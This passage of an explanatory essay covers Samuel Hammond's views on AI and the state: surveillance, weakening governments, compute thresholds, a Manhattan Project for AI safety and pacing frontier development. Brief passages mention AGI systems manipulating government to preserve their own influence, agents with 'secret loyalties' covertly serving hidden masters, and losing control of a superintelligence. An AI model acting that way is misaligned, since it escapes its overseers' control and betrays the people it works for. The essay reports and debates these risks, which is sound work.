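which is negative whenever *c* is greater than *b*/(*n* − 1). In a city of a million people, the harm to each bystander need only exceed about a millionth of the benefit for everybody to end up worse off. (This assumes that every wearer can spy on everyone else, which is truer online than in the street.)

The glasses stand for AI's ability to extract information from data that used to reveal little. Hammond's examples include recognising people by their walk, finding them in a room from disturbances in the WiFi signal, and working out what someone is typing from the sound. Society can respond by changing its norms, which here means embracing nudism. It can adapt, with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or it can ban the glasses and build an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's eyewear. (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state that keeps the peace.)

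Very few people may determine which response wins. Hammond expects dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, but rare misuse can lead to rules for everyone. After nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States responded with airport security, the Patriot Act and new surveillance. He thinks the country overreacted, citing an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year, and points out that the security measures outlasted the fear. If AI creates similar risks everywhere, more and more shared places could operate like airports.

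He says this puts liberal democracy on a "knife edge". One risk is an AI Leviathan that restores order through total surveillance. The other is that governments fail to adapt and lose authority to faster private organisations.

In Part II of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond explains why he expects liberal governments to weaken. The size of a state depends partly on what it costs to monitor people. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that railways and the telegraph helped the American federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by letting politicians monitor distant officials. AI cuts monitoring costs much further, but constitutional rights stop liberal governments from using the most intrusive methods, while private companies face fewer limits and adopt AI faster. For example, a court can't force a defendant to take a lie-detector test, but an employer could secretly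 run one on a video of a job interview, even if the law forbids it.

Services would then come under private control. Part III of *AI and Leviathan* models this on the taxi trade, where ride-sharing apps cut taxis' share of trips in New York from about 90% to about 10% in five years and replaced a public regulator with company ratings. By the 2040s of his scenario, private cities scan every vehicle at the gate, and America survives as an "archipelago of micro-jurisdictions". He defends private control partly by arguing that people who dislike it can leave. In his own scenario, though, few people venture outside the secure zones, so the right to leave would be of little use.

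By 2024 he had turned this into a general rule. In Part VII of the theses, "Technological transitions cause regime changes", he argues that even in the best case an intelligence explosion would probably bring state collapse or a change of regime. In Part VIII he calls liberal democratic capitalism a "technologically-contingent equilibrium", meaning that it works under particular technological conditions and may not outlast them. He expects institutions created after an intelligence explosion to have little in common with liberal democratic capitalism. He also thinks that rapid change makes wars more likely and encourages utopian movements that usually end badly, and that explosive growth implies massive violations of property rights. Giving everyone powerful AI could hasten the AI Leviathan, he argues, because some people would do irreversible damage with it and the public would then demand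 surveillance.

### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) restate the argument in academic form in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They borrow a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which Hammond had already used in 2023. In this framework, liberty survives in a narrow corridor where the state and society are about equally strong. If the state gets too strong, the result is a "despotic Leviathan", and if it gets too weak, an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could lead to an absent Leviathan if individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than the government does.

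The paper's best example is Tesla's 2022 recall of its self-driving software, which American regulators required because the software rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers regularly do. The law had always forbidden this, but the police could use their discretion. Software made every violation visible. Legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be patchy, so perfect enforcement could make ordinary rules oppressive without anyone voting to tighten them.

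Bullock and colleagues also argue that even if AGI is aligned and obedient, the people who control it can use it to destroy freedom. Automating agencies without deliberate safeguards, they say, would naturally leave very few people making the decisions. They cite research suggesting that manufacturing jobs made democracy more likely because organised workers were hard to suppress. By the same logic, AI that replaces workers and officials would take away some of people's power to refuse.

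### Does the analogy hold?

X-ray glasses show what is there, whereas AI guesses. Hammond claims that AI can detect lies from a snapshot of a face with more than 93% accuracy. Suppose it is 93% accurate for liars and honest people alike, and one airline passenger in a thousand is lying about something dangerous. Among 1,000 passengers, it would probably catch the liar but also accuse about 70 honest people. The world would be less transparent than the analogy suggests, but that is little comfort, because a government or an employer might act on the guesses anyway.

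The historical precedent is weaker than the thought experiment. Hammond's "null hypothesis" is that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which he links to the English Civil War. But the press had existed for two centuries by then, so its effects are hard to separate from those of everything else that changed in the meantime. He also dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that enforced them, in 1641, the year before the war began, and brought licensing back in 1643. The correct order partly supports him, since the flood of pamphlets came before the fighting, but it also suggests that the political crisis freed the press at least as much as the press caused the crisis. Venice was one of Europe's great printing centres by 1500, yet its republic lasted until 1797.

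His wider list of precedents (the agricultural revolution, printing and industrialisation) is also selective. All three came with changes of regime, but he leaves out electricity and the telephone, which transformed daily life without overthrowing the governments of Britain or the United States.

Another difficulty is that the theory predicts opposite outcomes, so more surveillance and weaker government both seem to confirm it. It becomes testable only when Hammond says who adopts AI faster. He expects a state like China to tighten its control and America's government to lose ground to private providers. It would count against the pessimistic version if a liberal government adopted AI quickly, kept its powers limited and held on to its authority. Hammond wants that outcome, however, and thinks it is possible.

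Even if the precedent holds, it points to upheaval more than to permanent ruin. Seventeenth-century England went through war and regicide but ended the century with a stronger Parliament and more religious toleration. Hammond wrote that new freedoms can be oppressive "at least in the short run". Most of what he describes in the series is therefore not an existential risk in itself, though an AI Leviathan ruling the whole world could be one if nobody could ever remove it.

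### How one danger feeds the other

Hammond connects the two dangers at the end of Part III, in a scenario set just before 2045. The American state has largely broken up, and engineers in a free city in California are about to switch on a superintelligence. They know the danger, and no authority is left to stop them. "And that is why the order of AI risks matters," he wrote. Even without killing anyone, earlier stages of AI may wreck the institutions people will need when the deadly stage comes.

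This is a better argument for taking the politics seriously than the comparison with the printing press, because it doesn't depend on history repeating itself. But it assumes that institutions will have time to decay before superintelligence arrives. If the forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years are right, today's institutions will face it, and they will be intact but probably too slow.

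The order of the dangers also explains why, in 2023, he wrote mostly about AI's indirect effects on institutions and called the focus on what AI might do directly an "enormous blind spot." The 2024 theses give loss of control and political upheaval about equal space. The 2025 paper is mainly about politics, though Bullock and colleagues also warn that AGI systems might manipulate the machinery of government to preserve their own influence. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* put alignment first, after models had escaped.

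In November 2026 Hammond listed threats his team had published on, including cyberattacks, the possible end of public-key encryption, and AI agents with "secret loyalties" on government computers. An agent with a secret loyalty covertly serves someone other than the people it appears to work for. Such an agent would be both a failure of control for the government and a seizure of power by whoever the agent obeyed.

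## How does he reconcile these fears with pro-innovation politics?

To address these dangers, Hammond would have the government watch a few companies very closely and deregulate most other sectors. In *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), he wrote that the best policy probably combines "targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors". Both policies follow from his belief that AGI is near. If it is, the government needs to know what the leading laboratories have built, and everyone else needs the freedom to adapt.

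In July 2023, Hammond sent the White House science office a comment, *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023). That December, he gave a House subcommittee testimony on White House AI policy, *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023).

### A filter for the largest models

Hammond wants oversight to start with a training compute threshold. Only developers whose training runs exceed it would have to test their models for safety and disclose the results. He calls this "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", though only as a temporary measure. Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but it is simple and fairly robust.

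The usual alternative to regulating AI by training compute is to regulate it by its uses or their risks, as the EU does in its AI Act. Hammond thinks this sounds friendlier to markets but often reaches much further into the economy. Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that a rule about uses has to cover everyone who uses AI, while a rule about training covers only the few companies that train the largest models. He added that when a compute threshold covers the wrong model, it is a weak one that somebody trained wastefully, which is a small mistake.

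Over time, though, a fixed threshold also misses strong models. Hammond cited a figure in 2023 that better algorithms double effective compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold three years later with a sixteenth of the compute, and the rule would not apply. A threshold in dollars has the same weakness, because the same money buys a more capable model every year.

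Critics often suspect such rules of regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to shut out smaller rivals. Hammond replies that requiring testing and disclosure for training runs above $100 million is neither capture nor a meaningful barrier to entry, because they cost so little compared with the computing. If the tests cost $1 million, they would add 1% to the cost of the cheapest run covered. Mowshowitz strongly agreed, and said developers should worry less about paying for a test than about failing it.

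Waiting for permission to release a model could cost a company far more than testing it. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, pointed out that laboratories recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a company expected to earn back $1 billion over 20 weeks, a two-week delay could cost it up to $100 million. Hammond's argument therefore holds for tests that don't delay a release, but not for a system in which officials decide when a model goes on sale.

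He also defended the Biden administration's use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president special powers over industry, to make frontier developers disclose what they were doing. He argued that people who doubt AGI is near can still support disclosure, because it imposes little burden and preserves the government's option to act later if they turn out to be wrong.

### Why other rules can wait

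Hammond thinks it is unwise to write comprehensive AI laws at a turning point, when nobody yet knows what kinds of systems they will have to cover. For example, he wrote in his November 2026 post on Super Intelligence that lawmakers lack a definition of a humanoid robot that would not accidentally cover a Roomba. He would rather give officials discretion to respond as events unfold.

Hammond thinks the main legal obstacles to using AI commercially are in older laws. For example, a law that allows only licensed professionals to give some kind of advice blocks an AI system however good its advice is. He wants states to modernise their own services and create regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try products under relaxed rules, instead of passing a patchwork of AI safety laws. He also argued that extra procedures for federal agencies using AI, such as those in a Biden directive, raise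 the risk of "systemic government failure".

Mowshowitz accepted most of this but worried about waiting too long, because AI moves faster than government. He thought a California safety bill, SB 1047, was a reasonable second best while Congress did nothing. He also rejected the claim about federal agencies, since he expected systemic failure if they adopted AI with no such policies at all. Short timelines support both sides of this argument, because they make it more likely that a detailed law will be obsolete when it takes effect, but also that a legislature that waits for the technology to settle will never get the chance to act.

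### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

A year before the theses, Hammond proposed much heavier government intervention in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), which expanded on his Politico essay. He called for a joint project between the federal government and the leading AI companies, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government would compel the companies to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. It would also build high-security data centres isolated from outside networks, open large models to outside researchers, and train models for its own use.

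He sorted AI research into tiers, like those for biological laboratories:

| Tier | Work covered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Using or extending existing large models | None |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Confidential disclosure, safety tests, outside audits, closed weights |
| Red | The riskiest research, including the largest training runs | Only in secure, government-owned data centres |

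Green covered nearly every commercial product of the time. One segment of Wright (2023), *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a podcast recorded that May, is titled "Let a thousand GPT-4 (but not GPT-5) plug-ins bloom".

Hammond did not want to slow AI down. He wanted the government to train models well beyond what companies could afford, including some that might be dangerous, so that it could see what was coming years in advance. Companies had little reason to pay for experiments that wouldn't lead to a product, such as deliberately training a model to misbehave. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at $200 million at most and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money, enough for 120 such runs.

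Hammond admitted that the project risked leaping to superintelligence, the thing it was supposed to study. But he argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, "we're either dead anyway" or the project will produce solid grounds for shutting everything down. He left out the possibility that the project would build a system nobody else would have built for years and lose control of it before anyone understood the evidence. He also assumed that somebody would build superintelligence regardless, which he denied a year later.

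The plan shows that he objects to rulebooks more than to state power. He opposed sweeping licences for AI models because he thought they would stifle open-source research without stopping criminals, and that threatened industries would use the licensing process to protect themselves. He and Wright discussed the project again on 3 August 2026, in a segment titled "Sam's AI Manhattan Project–revisited". In his writing that summer, however, he argued for an agreement among the companies that would let them slow down together.

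### From mastering AI to pacing it

Hammond's American Affairs article *Common Sense on AI* opens with the Future of Life Institute's spring 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month moratorium on training the largest models. He explicitly proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety as an alternative to a pause, since the original project had set out to master atomic weapons, not to delay them. He discussed a safety megaproject with Gus Docker, the institute's podcast host, in an interview that The Cognitive Revolution later reposted.

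Part V of the theses is titled "Accelerate vs. decelerate is a false dichotomy". Hammond compares innovation to a search down branching paths, and says survival probably depends more on the path than on the speed, "except insofar as speed collapses our window to shift paths". Mowshowitz agrees that the path matters more, but thinks acceleration is still a useful idea, because one key advance in AI tends to lead to the next, and because people need time to discover which paths exist.

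By August 2026, the exception about speed had become Hammond's main concern. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading laboratories had published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in late July. It eventually had 1,386 signatories, who asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate pause.

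Hammond backed the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Hammond wrote that several American companies were about to automate the whole cycle of AI research. So far, human delays had left gaps between models, which gave researchers time to test them and defenders time to prepare. Without those delays, he expected a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months.

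That would be a speed-up of about 90 to 180 times, and he doesn't show how he got that figure. Under the simple model R = √(L × C), a 90-fold speed-up requires 8,100 times as much labour with today's computers, or 810 times as much with ten times the computing power. He may believe AI can supply that labour, or that thinking can replace most experiments. He also noted that a linear regression on release dates predicts roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted that daily releases made sense. A straight line fitted to the shrinking gaps between releases must soon reach zero, so the regression is better evidence that releases are speeding up than that they will become daily.

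His remedy was an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets competing companies cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law. The companies would share safety practices, report incidents, monitor the models they use internally and pay for an independent body to test them. They would also enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

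Critics of the employees' statement accused the industry of regulatory capture and naivety about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also asked why the companies needed Washington's help to stop work they could stop themselves. Hammond answers that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each loses by slowing down alone. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed, arguing that if the danger is great enough, a company gains by stopping even when its rivals carry on, and that its example makes it easier for them to stop too.

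Others objected that pacing AI would be illiberal. Hammond replied that liberalism began when people jointly deferred to a higher power so that they could stop killing one another, and that an uncoordinated intelligence explosion could damage liberty far more than pacing would. He said that "gesturing at philosophical abstractions" would not resolve the crisis. He said less about China, but wrote that cooperation with Beijing would have to wait until American companies had solved the problem among themselves.

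### Open weights and chips

Hammond worried much less about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, than about frontier research. In 2024, he wrote that no major open model had yet been dangerous, that the benefits of releasing models such as Llama 3 were immense, and that restrictions could keep defensive tools from people who needed them. He thought the government should watch large companies, since only they could afford the most dangerous models at first. He did set a limit on openness, noting by analogy that "releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony."

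He also predicted that within two years frontier models would be so capable that even many open-source advocates would consider them too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz gave this about a 25% chance, because he expected advocates to hold out until a catastrophe. The evidence so far favours Mowshowitz. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies published a letter defending open weights on 24 July 2026. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, and OpenAI joined later. They argued that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The letter doesn't settle the prediction, since a company can defend open weights in general and keep its own strongest model closed, as OpenAI does. But it does make Hammond's claim that the debate was "mainly a debate about Meta" look dated.

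Hammond also predicted that the gap between closed and open models would grow. In his August 2026 statement, however, he worried that defenders had little time before open-weight versions of Anthropic's Mythos appeared.

He has consistently supported restrictions on hardware. He wrote in 2024 that the most robust forms of AI governance would involve chips and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz saw no viable alternative. TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), a summary of an April interview, reports that he complained tariff chaos was distracting the Commerce Department from blocking $16 billion of Nvidia H20 chips bound for China. He also proposed using $600 billion of tariff revenue to build 200 small nuclear reactors, because he thought electricity was America's longer-run bottleneck. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) lists a paper on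 strengthening export controls among his recent work. A chip ban is a heavy restriction on Nvidia, but like a compute threshold it burdens very few companies.

### Trump as the high-variance choice

In 2024, Hammond wrote that it "genuinely isn't obvious" whether Trump or Biden would be better on existential risk. But he argued that the more someone expected AI to go badly by default, the more they should favour Trump, because Trump was "so much higher variance".

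Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and humanity survives only if they turn out at least two points better than average. If the standard deviation is one point, the chance of survival is about 2%, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to 16%. The same gamble is a bad one for an optimist. If the average outcome is already one point better than what survival requires, doubling the standard deviation cuts the chance of survival from 84% to 69%.

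Mowshowitz accepted that a pessimist could reason this way, but he thought Biden was better on average, because Biden had issued an executive order on AI that Trump had pledged to repeal. In the pessimist's example, Trump could lower the average by up to two points before the extra variance stopped helping. So the objection weakens Hammond's argument without refuting it. Hammond never said how badly he expected AI to go, so it isn't clear whether the argument applied to him.

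Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and with it the disclosure rule Hammond had defended. In 2026, the administration moved partway back toward oversight. Trump signed an order on voluntary evaluations of frontier models. Ball, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, called it a win for the administration's "safety contingent" over its accelerationists, but thought it was a mistake that prepared the ground for licensing. In June, Washington recalled Anthropic's flagship models overnight, according to the West Virginia University newsletter *From the AI Frontier* (2026). That summer the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for testing frontier models. The framework was officially voluntary, but Mowshowitz told readers in *AI #179 Part 2* to treat it as mandatory.

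Then Trump rejected calls from the heads of the leading laboratories for a coordinated slowdown, Garekar (2026) reported in September in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In early October the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the laboratories must own their risks and that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). A day later, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* the creation of a group under the director of national intelligence that included Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. Hammond was right to expect high variance, but it is much harder to tell whether it has made survival more likely.

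### Allies and opponents in both camps

Hammond tells accelerationists that people can want faster progress in housing, medicine and space and still fear advanced AI. Building AGI, he wrote, carries "singular risks" and calls for the seriousness of a scientific project. He also rejected the idea that safety advocates dominate Washington, where he thought the accelerationist lobby was far stronger. Mowshowitz agreed with all of this. Writing about the 2026 dispute, he argued that the two sides disagree more about how fast AI will improve than about how fast they want it to. Opponents of pacing want progress that is quick by historical standards, and most of its supporters would be happy with that speed but fear a sudden jump to a much faster one.

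Yet Hammond's political sympathies are mostly with the pro-innovation side. He wrote that libertarians, Christian conservatives and members of e/acc, the online accelerationist movement, understand AI and government far better than the average progressive. He described e/acc and effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work, as two forms of the same rationalism, one Nietzschean and the other rooted in Christian humanism. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed, arguing that effective altruists say they are utilitarians and people should believe them.

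Safety advocates have found plenty to use in his work. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology told him in 2025 that a TED talk by Raskin's colleague Tristan Harris had borrowed from one of Hammond's talks, and that Hammond seemed to have borrowed material on surveillance from theirs. Mowshowitz agreed with 71 of the 95 theses, disagreed with 23 and couldn't decide on one. Some of the theses were plain facts or claims only that something "may" happen, so he estimated that he agreed with about 60% of the rest.

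### Is light oversight enough?

In his 2024 theses, Hammond didn't specify who could stop a dangerous model, though the government would learn about it through tests and disclosures. If superintelligence is dangerous however well alignment goes, as he wrote, a model could pass every safety test and still be one that nobody should have built. In his reply to the first thesis, Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to intervene as well as monitor. The option value of disclosure also depends on the government being able to act on what it learns.

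Hammond could answer that in 2024 the government mainly lacked information, and that officials who have it can find the power to act when they need to. The June recall supports that answer, since Washington intervened overnight. But it also shows the risk of relying on official discretion, which gives companies little warning and few rules to appeal to.

His other proposals come closer to filling the gap. In 2023, he proposed confining the riskiest training to government data centres, and in 2026 he wanted companies to enforce delays on one another. Both plans would leave most of the economy alone but place strict limits on the few companies they cover, which is a coherent way to combine fear of superintelligence with deregulation elsewhere. However, the 2026 plan depends on companies choosing to join and on a president who has rejected a slowdown.

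Even a strict rule could miss the new capabilities if its threshold is based on the size of a model's initial training run. Hammond wrote in August 2026 that these capabilities came mostly from longer post-training, the stage after initial training, on older computing clusters. He also noted that no law explicitly stops a company from letting a self-improving system run indefinitely for internal use, where a recall of released products would come too late. One commentator quoted by Transformer said that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew. If Hammond is right that automated research will bring a leap a day, the government could miss about thirty leaps during a delay that long.
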